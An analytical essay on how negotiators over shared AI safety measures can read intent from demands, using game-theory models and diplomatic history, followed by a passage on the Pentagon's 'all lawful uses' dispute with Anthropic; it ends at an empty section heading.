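# Signalling and reading intent in negotiations over shared AI safety commitments

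## What is being negotiated, and why trust decides the outcome

Governments and AI developers have begun to negotiate over joint safety measures, such as warning each other of incidents, testing models before release, admitting inspectors to data centres and limiting the size of training runs, the large computations that produce new models. Many of these measures protect a party only if the other side also complies, and some leave a party that complies worse off if the other side cheats. Each negotiator therefore has to judge whether the other side would keep an agreement or exploit it, based on what that side demands, concedes and does. Scholars of international relations have worked on this problem since the early 1950s, when John Herz and Herbert Butterfield described the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes to protect itself make others less secure.

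Suppose two governments with large AI programmes both fear that the most powerful systems could escape human control, and both would gain from a limit on the largest training runs. The first government says it needs only assurance that the second is keeping to the limit, which a count of the chips in the biggest data centres would provide. But its draft treaty would let inspectors enter any data centre, including military ones, and copy the records of what ran there. This is an excess demand, meaning one that goes beyond what the party making it says it needs.

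The second government can explain the draft in several ways, and the text would be the same in each case. The first government may be security-seeking, meaning it would keep an agreement if it trusted the other side to keep it, and may have added the extra clauses because it fears cheating that a chip count would miss. It may be asking for a lot so it can settle for less. Or it may be exploitative (international relations writers often say "greedy"), meaning it would use the other side's restraint to gain an advantage, and may want the records for its spies.

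### Who negotiates with whom

Some of these negotiations are between governments. The United States and China have agreed to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Others are between developers. In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. A government can also negotiate with a single developer, as when the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic let it use Claude models for all lawful purposes.

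The bargaining position differs considerably between these cases. No court has authority over two governments, while a government can legislate against a developer or withdraw its contracts. The cases also overlap. Researchers at CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, point out that private companies lead much of the innovation in AI and that their incentives may diverge from those of their home state. A foreign government may not distinguish between the company and the state. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research finding that Chinese military analysts, reacting to the Go-playing system AlphaGo from Google's DeepMind, treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. A developer may therefore send a message on its government's behalf without either intending it.

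### Private information and two games

All of these negotiations are hard because each party has private information, meaning things it knows about itself that the other cannot observe. The most important is what it would do with an advantage. Game theorists call these hidden characteristics a party's type. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could reassure its rivals, and the characteristic that matters in their analysis is how far Washington would want to use an overwhelming AI lead to threaten other countries' survival. The treaty example has only two types, security-seeking and exploitative. From here on, trust means the probability that one party assigns to the other being security-seeking.

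How much trust matters depends on which game the parties are playing. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race, although both would have preferred mutual restraint. Slantchev (2006), reviewing the political scientist Andrew Kydd's *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*, remarked that analyses of cooperation between states usually assume this game. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal paper on states' duty to regulate AI, treats AI development as a prisoner's dilemma without qualification, and adds that the dilemma is a basic barrier to cooperation where no third party can enforce a bargain. Trust does not help a party with these preferences, because it would race even if it were certain that the other side would hold back.

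In an assurance game, each side does best by matching what the other does, whether that is restraint or racing. The older name is the stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a hare if they expect the other to wander off. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable because neither side gains by changing course alone. Each side's expectations of the other determine which outcome occurs.

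In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks, is an assurance game, which they call a "trust dilemma". They start from two premises held by advocates of an American race, that the first superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states care above all about survival. They argue that these premises give a rival reason to attack the project before it succeeds. The leader may also lose control of a system strong enough to defeat any army, and even a system under control would give a handful of people the means to overturn their own country's constitution. A state that understood these risks would prefer that nobody build superintelligence, and would build it only if it expected the other side to.

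Much of this argument depends on the premise about survival, which rules out by assumption a state that wants to dominate others and thinks the risk worth running. Katzke and Futerman can reasonably assume this because they set out to refute racers on the racers' own terms, but a negotiator cannot assume it about the other government.

### How much trust restraint requires

The table uses invented payoffs for a security-seeking party to show how trust affects its decision. Each side can restrain, which means keeping to the agreed limit, or race. The rival restrains if it is security-seeking and races if it is exploitative.

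| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Party restrains | 4 | 0 |
| Party races | 3 | 2 |

Call the party's trust *t*. If it restrains, it gets 4 with probability *t* and 0 otherwise, so it can expect

4 × *t* + 0 × (1 − *t*) = 4*t*.

If it races, it gets 3 with probability *t* and 2 otherwise, which comes to

3 × *t* + 2 × (1 − *t*) = 2 + *t*.

Restraint is the better choice when 4*t* > 2 + *t*, which simplifies to *t* > 2/3. Two thirds is the trust threshold, above which entering an agreement is better for a party than staying out. At exactly two thirds, the party is indifferent.

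A party with trust of 80 percent expects 3.2 from restraint and 2.8 from racing, so it restrains itself. At 60 percent it expects 2.4 from restraint and 2.6 from racing, so it races. A government can therefore prefer mutual restraint to every other outcome, think its rival is probably honest, and still race. Observers cannot conclude that a government is exploitative just because it races.

The threshold depends on two differences in the table. The party gains 1 by restraining if its rival also restrains (4 instead of 3), but loses 2 by restraining if its rival races (0 instead of 2). The threshold is the loss divided by the sum of the loss and the gain, which is again two thirds. Acharya and Ramsay (2013), in *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, derive the same formula for assurance games in general.

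Restraint becomes more likely if the parties trust each other more, or if the payoffs change so that they need less trust. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) sets out both approaches for competing AI companies. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which covers agreements between two racing blocs, takes the second approach and looks for the type of agreement under which the first side to defect gains the least. If better treaty design cut the payoff for racing alone from 3 to 2, the threshold would fall from two thirds to one half.

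Danger can also lower the threshold. Suppose a race by either side brings a risk of disaster that lowers everyone's payoff by 3. Mutual restraint still yields 4, but the other payoffs drop to 0 for racing alone, −1 for a mutual race and −3 for restraining while the rival races. The loss from misplaced restraint is still 2, but the gain from matching restraint grows from 1 to 4, so the threshold falls to one third. This arithmetic underlies Katzke and Futerman's claim that inspection could be far from perfect and still support an agreement on superintelligence.

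In one of Katzke and Futerman's own examples, however, the United States decides to build. It puts the chance of losing control of its own system at 10 percent and the chance that China would build one if America held back at 20 percent, and it regards a Chinese success as no better than loss of control. On those figures alone, America would be safer holding back only if it were more than 90 percent sure that China would do the same, a much higher requirement than two thirds. Katzke and Futerman think the other dangers of a race, including war, lower that requirement, but how far depends on how large those dangers are, and governments will not agree on that.

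The illustration is also too optimistic in assuming that a security-seeking rival always restrains, because such a rival has its own threshold and its own doubts. Suppose a party is 80 percent sure that its rival is security-seeking, and 80 percent sure that such a rival would trust it enough to restrain. The chance of restraint is then 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 percent, which is just short of the two-thirds threshold, so the party races.

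### Why the parties may not agree on the game

The assurance game becomes a prisoner's dilemma if the table's payoff for racing against a restrained rival is 5 instead of 3. Racing is then the better choice whatever the rival does, and no amount of trust will produce restraint. A party might assign that payoff because it wants to dominate its rival, or it might have no such aim and think the technology is fairly safe and the economic prize enormous.

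*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models how such estimates change the game. Two states each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause, and racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. If both states rate catastrophe as less bad than the rival's victory, they race. The prisoner's dilemma falls within this region of the model, which is widest when the two are nearly level. If they rate catastrophe as somewhat worse than the rival's victory, a mutual pause becomes stable, but each will pause only if it expects the other to. If they rate it as bad enough, each pauses whatever the other does. In another region, the leader pauses while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. The paper is a preprint and its 15 percent is an assumption drawn from surveys of researchers, so the borders between regions deserve little weight. The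 more durable point is that states act on how bad they perceive the outcomes to be, so two governments with the same evidence can place themselves in different regions.

Public argument does not always help to tell the games apart. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, which objected that a moratorium by America alone would give China an enormous advantage. That may well be right, but it would be true in either game, because restraining while the rival races brings the worst payoff in the assurance game too.

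Even a small doubt about which game they are in can lead two countries to race. Acharya and Ramsay model two countries that are unsure whether they are in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game, each with its own slightly inaccurate reading. A country whose reading clearly indicates a prisoner's dilemma races. A country with a slightly more favourable reading also races, because it knows that its rival may have the less favourable one. The same reasoning applies to each more favourable reading in turn, so both countries end up racing however favourable their readings and however small the errors. When the errors are spread evenly, this happens whenever the trust threshold is above one half, as it is in the illustration, but cooperation can survive if the threshold is below one half.

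Acharya and Ramsay offer the endless chain of "do they know that we know" as a metaphor for leaders' suspicions about how others see them, since no cabinet reasons through it. They think their assumptions fit the lead-up to the First World War, when states misjudged what military technology favoured, better than the lead-up to the Second, when Germany wanted to overturn the existing order. Negotiators over AI have reason to worry about both problems, because they are unsure how much an AI lead is worth and what the other side would do with one.

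Disagreement about the game is therefore a reason to study the other side's intent. A government may refuse a limit on training because it thinks the danger is exaggerated, because it expects to be cheated, or because it wants to win. Evidence from safety tests might move a government that doubts the danger, and better inspection might move one that fears cheating. Neither would do much to move a government that wants to win, which will hold back only if racing no longer benefits it. The refusal looks the same from outside in all three cases, so a negotiator who misjudges the reason will offer the wrong remedy.

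### What a party wants, how hard it will fight, and whether it can be held to its word

The word "intentions" covers several questions, and evidence on one is easy to mistake for evidence on another. The payoffs in the table describe a party's aims, meaning whether it prefers mutual restraint to an advantage over its rival. They do not describe its resolve, which is its willingness to accept losses rather than give up a demand. Patell and Guest take an example from the political scientist James Fearon, in which a state mobilises troops in a crisis. The state shows that it will accept losses to get its way, but other governments learn little about what it would do after that. In the treaty example, suppose the first government threatens to leave the talks unless inspectors can enter military sites. A security-seeking government terrified of hidden training runs might do that, and so might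 an exploitative one that badly wants the records. An exploitative party can also have weak resolve and drop its demand at the first objection, but that does not make it safe to trust.

The ability to commit is a separate matter. Patell and Guest distinguish conflicts that would end if each side fully knew the other's motives and capabilities from conflicts in which a party would later have an incentive to break its promise. Full disclosure does not remove that incentive. A party can sincerely promise restraint today because it values mutual restraint at 4 and racing alone at 3, then make a technical breakthrough that raises the value of racing alone to 5. To hold the party to its promise, the agreement has to change what the party can do or how much it would lose by breaking its word.

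The understanding that the American and Chinese presidents reached in November 2026 may be sincere, but it falls well short of a firm commitment. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but no written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Neither president would therefore have an easy way to show that the other had broken the agreement.

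Governments also make promises that only companies can carry out. Paul Triolo of the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told VOA that before Washington and Beijing can warn each other of AI incidents, each needs a domestic system that requires major AI companies to report serious ones. Without such a system, a government could promise in good faith to pass on warnings but fail to do so because it never learned of an incident.

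## What a demand beyond stated needs reveals

A term in a draft is in excess if the party proposing it could meet its stated need without it. In the treaty example, a chip count would meet the first government's stated need, so the clauses on entering military sites and copying records are in excess.

The stated need may differ from the real one. The first government may have intelligence about a hidden training site that it cannot mention without exposing its source. A demand that looks excessive would then fit its real need quite closely. A party can also disguise an ambitious demand by inflating the need. If the first government had said from the start that only full records would reassure it, the same draft would not have exceeded its stated need. If a party says only that it needs "safety", nobody can tell which of its terms go beyond that need.

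A demand beyond a party's stated needs shows that the party has left something unexplained, and the other side has to work out what. Many of the possible explanations are innocent, but their number does not make any of them likely.

### Why parties ask for more than they say they need

Espionage, room for bargaining and fear of cheating could each explain the extra clauses in the treaty example. A security-seeking government might also write them to insure itself against needs it cannot foresee. Treaties are hard to reopen and AI methods change quickly, so it might ask for access to every data centre now in case developers learn to spread a large training run over many small sites, which a count at only the biggest sites would miss.

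Precedent also matters, because a government that leaves military sites out of this treaty may find it hard to bring them into the next one. In *The Scope of Demands*, a chapter of his book on diplomacy, the political scientist Trager (2017) recalls the strategist Thomas Schelling's related remark that the United States could hardly offer to give up California and then convince anyone that it would surrender no more territory. Principles also shape what a government can decently ask for. Trager notes that Hitler could demand the Sudetenland in the name of the Germans who lived there, but could not demand "three quarters of Czechoslovakia". A government that defends inspection on the principle that the same rules apply everywhere may have to ask for every site, including those that do not interest it.

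Some demands exceed a government's stated needs because people at home insist on them. A president whose legislature will reject any treaty that exempts military sites has to ask for access to them, even if the president's own experts consider it unnecessary. Trager mentions leaders who believe they need a certain minimum outcome to stay in power, and who therefore see little difference between outcomes below that minimum.

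A party can have several of these motives at once, and an excess term sometimes serves an aim that is neither innocent nor clearly exploitative. In February 1991, the United States threatened a ground offensive unless Iraq left Kuwait City within two days and all of Kuwait within seven. Iraq had already offered to leave the city in four days and the country in 21. Either timetable would have freed Kuwait, so the shorter one demanded more than that aim required. Trager explains that the difference mattered because Iraqi troops could not remove their equipment in seven days, and the United States by then wanted to weaken Iraq's army. Iraq would have been right to conclude that the United States wanted more than Kuwait's freedom. But weakening an army that has just invaded a neighbour can also protect that neighbour, so the demand alone did not show whether the United States was exploitative.

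### How much trust an excess demand should cost

How far an excess demand should lower trust depends on how often each type of party makes one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, turns this into a calculation. If *t* is the level of trust before the demand, *s* the share of security-seeking parties that over-ask and *e* the share of exploitative parties that do, then

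trust after the demand = *t* × *s* / (*t* × *s* + (1 − *t*) × *e*).

Suppose the second government starts with 70 percent trust that the first is security-seeking, and that 40 percent of security-seeking governments and 80 percent of exploitative ones over-ask. Out of 100 governments like the first, 70 would be security-seeking, of which 28 would over-ask, and 30 would be exploitative, of which 24 would over-ask. An excess demand would therefore come from a security-seeking government in 28 of 52 cases, so trust would fall to 54 percent. The table repeats the calculation for other invented rates and shows how trust changes if the first government asks only for what it says it needs.

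| Security-seeking parties that over-ask | Exploitative parties that over-ask | Trust after an excess demand | Trust after a modest demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 70% | 70% |
| 40% | 80% | 54% | 88% |
| 10% | 80% | 23% | 91% |

In the top row, both types over-ask equally often, so the demand carries no information and trust does not change. In the bottom row, hardly any security-seeking party over-asks, so the same draft is close to conclusive evidence of exploitative intent. Exploitative parties behave identically in all three rows, so a negotiator has to estimate how many honest governments would have made the demand, as well as whether an exploitative one would have.

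With the payoffs used earlier, the second government restrains itself only if its trust is above two thirds. It would have accepted the limit at its initial trust of 70 percent, but the demand lowers its trust to 54 percent, so it races. Because it started so close to the threshold, even a small difference in how often the two types over-ask can change its decision. Its trust falls to two thirds if 69 percent of security-seeking parties and 80 percent of exploitative ones over-ask. A government that started with trust of 90 percent would still have 82 percent after the demand in the middle row, and would sign. Two governments can therefore reason correctly from the same draft and the same rates but reach opposite decisions because their initial trust differed.

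Nobody has measured these rates for AI treaties, so a negotiator has to estimate them. The negotiator can usefully compare the demand with what the same government asks of its allies. If the government routinely opens talks with allies by demanding twice what it needs, an excess demand on a rival is weak evidence of anything. A demand for records would be stronger evidence if the government made it only of countries whose military research it would like to see.

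The rates can also change once the parties know that others are watching them. If a modest draft raises trust to 88 percent, an exploitative government has a reason to write one. The more often exploitative governments do this, the less a modest draft reveals. Some won't imitate honest governments, because a government that most wants the records would lose them by asking modestly. But one that mainly wants its rival to stop training gives up very little.

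### How a larger demand can show resolve

A large demand may also be evidence of resolve. James Fearon argued in 1995 that in one standard kind of bargaining, the size of a private demand reveals nothing about resolve, because a state that would never fight can demand as much as one that would. Trager (2013), in *How the scope of a demand conveys resolve*, changed some of Fearon's assumptions and reached a different result. A state that demands more gives up a compromise it could have had more easily, which only some states are willing to do.

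Trager's model has a demanding state and a receiving state, and three possible settlements: no concession, a compromise or a full concession. The two states want opposite things, and neither knows how resolved the other is. The demanding state may be willing to accept any settlement, or it may be ready to fight unless it gets at least the compromise, or unless it gets everything. The receiving state may be willing to concede everything, to go only as far as the compromise, or to fight rather than do either. The demanding state first says what it wants, and faces no direct penalty for whatever it says. The receiving state then chooses a settlement, and the demanding state accepts it or goes to war. In talks on AI, the equivalent of war would usually be walking out and racing to develop AI.

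Suppose a demanding state would accept anything, and values no concession at 0, the compromise at 2 and the full concession at 3. It thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the receiving state would concede everything, a 40 percent chance that it would stop at the compromise and a 40 percent chance that it would concede nothing. If the demanding state asks for the compromise, it has a 60 percent chance of getting it, for an expected value of 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. If it asks for everything, it has a 20 percent chance of success, for an expected value of 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. Otherwise it gets nothing, because a receiving state that believes only a full concession will prevent war has no reason to offer the compromise.

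The weak state therefore asks for the compromise, as does a state that would fight for the compromise but not for more. Only a state that would rather fight than accept the compromise demands everything, because doing so gives up the chance of the compromise. When the receiving state hears the full demand, it can be certain that the threat is real, even though making the demand carries no penalty in itself.

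This result requires that both sides gain something from avoiding a fight, and that a larger demand be more likely to fail even when the other side believes it. The first condition does not hold in Fearon's model, where the receiving state can divide the disputed good as finely as it likes and makes one take-it-or-leave-it offer. Once it knows how resolved the other state is, it offers just enough to make peace no worse than war for that state. The other state then gains nothing from a settlement, so it has no reason to be honest about what it would accept. Trager thinks both sides usually do gain in real negotiations, because they are choosing among a few distinct options or because a settlement needs both of them to act. A mutual limit on training runs fits the second case reasonably well, since neither side can produce it alone.

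The second condition does not hold when the other side is likely to give in. If the weak state thinks there is a 60 percent chance of a full concession and a further 20 percent chance of a compromise, asking for everything is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, while asking for the compromise is worth only 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. Every state then demands everything, and the demand reveals nothing. The signal can also fail when the other side is so stubborn that asking for a compromise is hopeless, or when the demanding state is so powerful that it can withstand a failed bluff.

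Drafts on AI safety usually cover several issues, which may make negotiators' statements more informative. *Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager 2010) found that when states bargain over two issues, costless statements about resolve can change beliefs dramatically, and that a state can sometimes make it certain that it will fight unless it gets its way on both.

In the model with a single issue, making a moderate demand makes a state look weaker. Suppose the receiving state starts out thinking there is a 30 percent chance that the other would accept anything, a 50 percent chance that it would fight for the compromise and a 20 percent chance that it would fight for everything. If the other state asks only for the compromise, the receiving state can rule out the last possibility, and the chance that the other would accept anything rises to 30 out of 80, or nearly 38 percent. A security-seeking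 government that fears looking weak therefore has one more reason to over-ask. The more security-seeking governments over-ask for this reason, the less an excess demand reveals about whether a government is exploitative.

### Opening bids and refusals

*Roundtable XI-16* (Maddux, Hall and colleagues, 2020) collects four reviews of Trager's book and his reply. One reviewer, Brian Rathbun, admired the book but doubted that its mechanism was as rational as it looked. He asked why a large demand should make the other side stop negotiating, since a rational negotiator would expect exaggeration, ignore it and answer with an outrageous demand or a compromise. Rathbun thinks that large demands put talks at risk because people take offence, and that Trager's theory works because spite is so common.

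Trager replied that his argument does not depend on outrage. Suppose a state learns that only surrendering its nuclear weapons programme will prevent an attack. If it refuses, it has no reason to give up some of its conventional forces instead, because that would weaken it without preventing the attack. It would do better to look for a protector or strike first. He accepted that his models depend on the parties holding certain expectations about each other, which may come from culture or from knowledge of how people react emotionally.

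Trager's reply is convincing for demands that the other side takes to be final, but Rathbun's objection still holds for opening bids. If everyone expects the demands in a first draft to shrink, a side can ask for more without giving up the compromise, so the size of its demands reveals little about its resolve. A refusal is much more informative when a compromise has already been offered, as in both crises that Trager uses to introduce his argument. Iraq had offered its own timetable before the United States insisted on a shorter one, and Austria turned down a specific proposal in 1859.

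Piedmont-Sardinia, which hoped to unite Italy, was then arranging a secret alliance with France, encouraging revolts in Austria's Italian provinces and holding manoeuvres near the Austrian border. Austria mobilised. The other powers proposed that Austria pull back its troops if Piedmont demobilised. Austria privately refused and insisted that Piedmont demobilise first. Everyone already knew what Austria would have preferred, and stating the refusal carried no penalty in itself. Yet Lord Loftus, the British ambassador to Austria, reported that he had "not the smallest hope" that Austria would agree to such a compromise.

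Trager thinks Loftus probably reasoned that Austria had given up a deal that Piedmont was much more likely to accept, and so must be willing to fight for the larger demand. This is a reconstruction, and Trager acknowledges that Loftus may also have thought that Austria, having made a threat, would not want others to catch it bluffing.

Marcus Holmes of William & Mary, another of the roundtable's reviewers, objected that Trager treats resolve and intention as the same thing. Austria showed that it would not back down, but that did not necessarily mean it intended to fight. A state in that position can also keep negotiating, look for allies or link the dispute to another issue.

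For negotiators judging whether to trust a counterpart, resolve is an even weaker sign of intent to exploit. Austria was defending provinces it already held against a neighbour, Piedmont, that was stirring up revolt in them. Fear explains Austria's insistence that Piedmont move first at least as well as ambition does. An observer who inferred from Austria's resolve that it was the exploitative party would have had little basis for doing so, and would have overlooked Piedmont's desire to redraw the map.

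Holmes also asked whether both sides would recognise the same demand as large. The first government in the treaty example may regard visits to military sites as routine, while the second regards them as an insult. The second would then be wrong to infer that the first had knowingly risked the talks. Trager agreed that the mechanism needs a shared idea of what is large, but pointed out that all deliberate communication depends on shared understandings. That is true, but parties that have seldom negotiated over AI may not have such an understanding yet.

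Holmes noted that most of Trager's cases concern what a state would do within days, weeks or sometimes months. But a limit on training runs has to hold for years, and a government's resolve when it refuses a compromise may be a poor guide to what it would accept or do after an election or a technical breakthrough.

### What British officials concluded from demands

Trager used British Foreign Office records to see whether officials actually reason from the size of demands. The office circulated a collection of documents, the Confidential Print, to ministers, its own officials and the monarch. According to *Diplomacy*, the book in which Trager's chapter appears, the collection contains nearly every important Foreign Office paper from the 1850s onwards. *The Inference Dataset* (2017), an appendix to the book, describes a database of the inferences in these papers about the security-related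 behaviour and intentions of Europe's other great powers between 1855 and July 1914.

Trager reports that almost 5 percent of the inferences the British drew from private diplomacy rested on the observation that a state's high demands risked leaving the talks without an agreement. In many of these cases, the British explicitly concluded that the state was resolved. Another 12 percent of the inferences concerned offers of concessions that the British took to be sincere. So officials did sometimes reason as the model predicts.

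Anne Sartori of MIT, who reviewed the book for the roundtable, praised the data but warned that diplomats write not only to record their thoughts but also to win support for a policy, or to make their own embassy look good or a rival country look bad. She added that they often write in too much of a hurry to know why they believe what they believe. Todd Hall of Oxford raised the problem of evidence that was never recorded because officials overlooked or ignored signals that did not suit their prejudices. Officials may therefore have invented respectable reasons for conclusions they had reached on other grounds, but they may also have drawn inferences from demands without writing them down. The 5 percent figure is best read as measuring how often officials openly gave this reason.

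Hall also doubted how widely the results apply. European diplomats of the period had similar training, aims and ideas of how to play the game, and he noted that the Bolsheviks at first did not even agree on which game they were playing. Trager himself concedes in his book that the findings depend on particular international cultures. Governments and AI developers have had much less time to develop common habits, so the same demand may convey less information between them than it did between Vienna and London.

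The percentages measure what officials concluded, and officials could be wrong. In 1906 the great powers met to settle their disputes over Morocco, and Germany insisted that France give up control of the Moroccan police. The British noted that Germany refused to discuss an intermediate compromise and concluded that it was more likely to hold out for its full demand. But Germany was less resolved than its demands had suggested, and it made concessions on the police that everyone understood were meant to keep the conference going.

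The same affair shows how easily an inference about how badly a state wants something can turn into one about its character. Trager writes that German threats over Morocco helped lead the British to see Germany as more aggressive than other nations, and that this view drew other powers together against it. The British may have been right that Germany was dangerous, but that conclusion needed evidence about what Germany would do with its gains, and hard bargaining over a police force provided little.

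### Why a dangerous party may ask for very little

A demand can also reveal something because of what the other side might do in response. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager, 2010) starts from a private exchange in 1876, when Russia asked Germany what it would do if Russia went to war with Austria-Hungary. Germany replied delicately that it could not guarantee its neutrality. Germany spent nothing to send this reply, no public heard it, and it was too vague to put Germany's reputation at stake. Russia nevertheless expected Germany to support Austria-Hungary from then on.

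Trager explains that both governments knew even a veiled threat could drive Russia into an alliance with France, Germany's great rival since their war six years earlier. Germany would not have run that risk for something it did not care about.

In the model he built on this idea, one state can threaten another or stay silent. The other state then decides whether to go ahead with the disputed action and whether to prepare for conflict, for example by arming or finding allies. Either side can then start a war. If preparing makes no difference, threats reveal nothing that would change the other side's behaviour, because a state that does not intend to fight loses nothing by making them. If preparing helps, making a threat is dangerous, and states with little resolve hold back.

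In Trager's worked example, the threatened state initially sees a 14 percent chance that the other state would fight. A threat raises that estimate to 31 percent, and silence cuts it to zero. The threatened state backs down 66 percent of the time after a threat and never after silence. Many of the threats are still bluffs, but fewer than there would be if bluffing were safe.

The example changes if the threatened state is itself more likely to be resolved. A threat would then probably make it prepare, so the states keenest to fight say nothing and hope to catch it off guard. In one such case, a threat raises the estimate from 14 percent to 49 percent, but silence lowers it only to 13 percent. Trager illustrates this reason for silence with Israel's attack on Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in 1981. Had Israel first demanded that Iraq stop building the reactor, Iraq would most likely have mobilised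 its air defences instead of complying. Some wars in the model happen only because a resolved state kept quiet, since the other side would have given way had it known of that resolve.

These results concern willingness to fight, but something similar probably applies to excess demands over AI. A government that demands entry to a rival's military data centres may prompt the rival to hide its chips, harden its sites or speed up its own programme. A government that sincerely wants a limit might accept that risk to get better inspection, but one that secretly plans to race ahead or sabotage its rival's data centres would prefer the rival to stay relaxed, so it has good reason to send a short, reasonable draft. The earlier calculation, in which a modest demand raised trust from 70 to 88 percent, assumed that only one exploitative party in five asks modestly. If the most dangerous parties are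 also the most careful about their drafts, a modest demand should raise trust much less.

### Offering exactly the stated need

Before deciding what an excess demand means, the second government can offer exactly what the first says it needs, which is a count of the chips in the biggest data centres. This is a form of screening, in which one side offers terms that different types of party would answer differently and learns from the answer. The offer also gives the first government, whose opening bid was ambiguous, a clear choice between accepting a compromise and rejecting it.

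Suppose 90 percent of the security-seeking governments that over-asked would accept such an offer, as would 40 percent of the exploitative ones. In the earlier calculation, 28 security-seeking and 24 exploitative governments made the excess demand, so about 25 security-seeking and 10 exploitative governments would accept. Acceptance therefore raises trust from 54 percent to 72 percent, back above the two-thirds threshold. About 3 security-seeking and 14 exploitative governments would refuse, so refusal cuts trust to 16 percent.

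The offer works because a government that over-asked for innocent reasons can usually settle for less. If it only wanted room to bargain, it already has what it came for, unlike a government that wanted the records. But the result depends on how often each type accepts. If exploitative governments learn to accept the offer and 80 percent of them do, acceptance raises trust only to 57 percent, and the second government still races. Security-seeking governments that over-asked because they fear hidden training sites will refuse a chip count for the same reason. If there are so many of these that only 60 percent of security-seeking governments accept, with the exploitative rate back at 40 percent, acceptance raises trust to 64 percent and refusal lowers it to 44 percent. The second government then won't sign after either answer.

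This offer also shows only whether the first government insists on the extra clauses, not whether it would keep to the limit itself. A government that planned to train in secret while its rival stood still would happily accept a count of its rival's chips. The second government can make the test harder by offering the count only if its own inspectors can count the chips in the first government's data centres. A government that planned to cheat would then have to accept inspection too, or explain why it will not.

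If the first government refuses, the second can ask what need the chip count fails to meet and make another offer to meet it. Inspectors could enter a suspicious military site and count chips there without copying any records, which would satisfy a government that fears hidden training runs but not one that wants to spy. A clause that reopens the treaty after a year would help a government that worries about new training methods, and a statement that the treaty sets no precedent might help one that worries about the next negotiation. A government that rejects every such offer and can name no need they leave unmet has few innocent explanations left. The last might be a hostile legislature at home, which outsiders can often check.

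Any such offer is also a concession, and the other side may conclude that more will follow. Trager recounts that when France sought peace during its war with Prussia in 1870 and listed what it was prepared to concede, the British ambassador judged that it would "yield almost anything" so long as it kept its territory. In his reply to the roundtable, he adds that these expectations can be self-fulfilling. In some situations, concessions are a sign of weakness if everyone treats them as one, while parties that are ready to see them as a search for mutual benefit will sometimes be right. Offering only what the other party said it needed gives some protection against this, because that party set the limit itself. The second government can stop there without explaining why it chose that point, and a party that wants more has to revise its own account of what it needs.

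## The Pentagon's demand for all lawful uses of Claude

In the winter of 2025–26, Anthropic made the US Department of Defense an offer of roughly this kind. The military could use the company's Claude models for almost anything except mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets with no human involved. The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. It still insisted on a contract covering "all lawful uses", which was an excess demand judged by its own account of its plans, and it blacklisted Anthropic when the company refused.

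### From contract to blacklist

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The usage policy for defence work had always prohibited the two uses. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing that policy and could not directly see how the department used the model.

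In the autumn of 2025, Anthropic and the department began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause allowing all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. From 4 December to 4 March, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, traded draft wording by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. On 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every department contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause.

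Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and shut it out of defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

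Amodei refused on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as a security risk and the other Claude as essential to security. The next afternoon, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company. Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March. The letter that followed was narrower than his announcement. *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) said it covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of defence contracts.

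The department relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In California, Lin ruled on 27 August that the measures were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's criticism of the government. She accepted that the department may choose its suppliers, but found no basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its own model. On 25 September, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other statute. The majority did not dispute Lin's conclusions but held that this statute requires no bad motive, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

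On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) argued that the court's past practice made a rehearing likely. No decision has been reported since, so at the start of December 2026 one designation had been overturned and the other was still in force.

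### What each side saw in the clause

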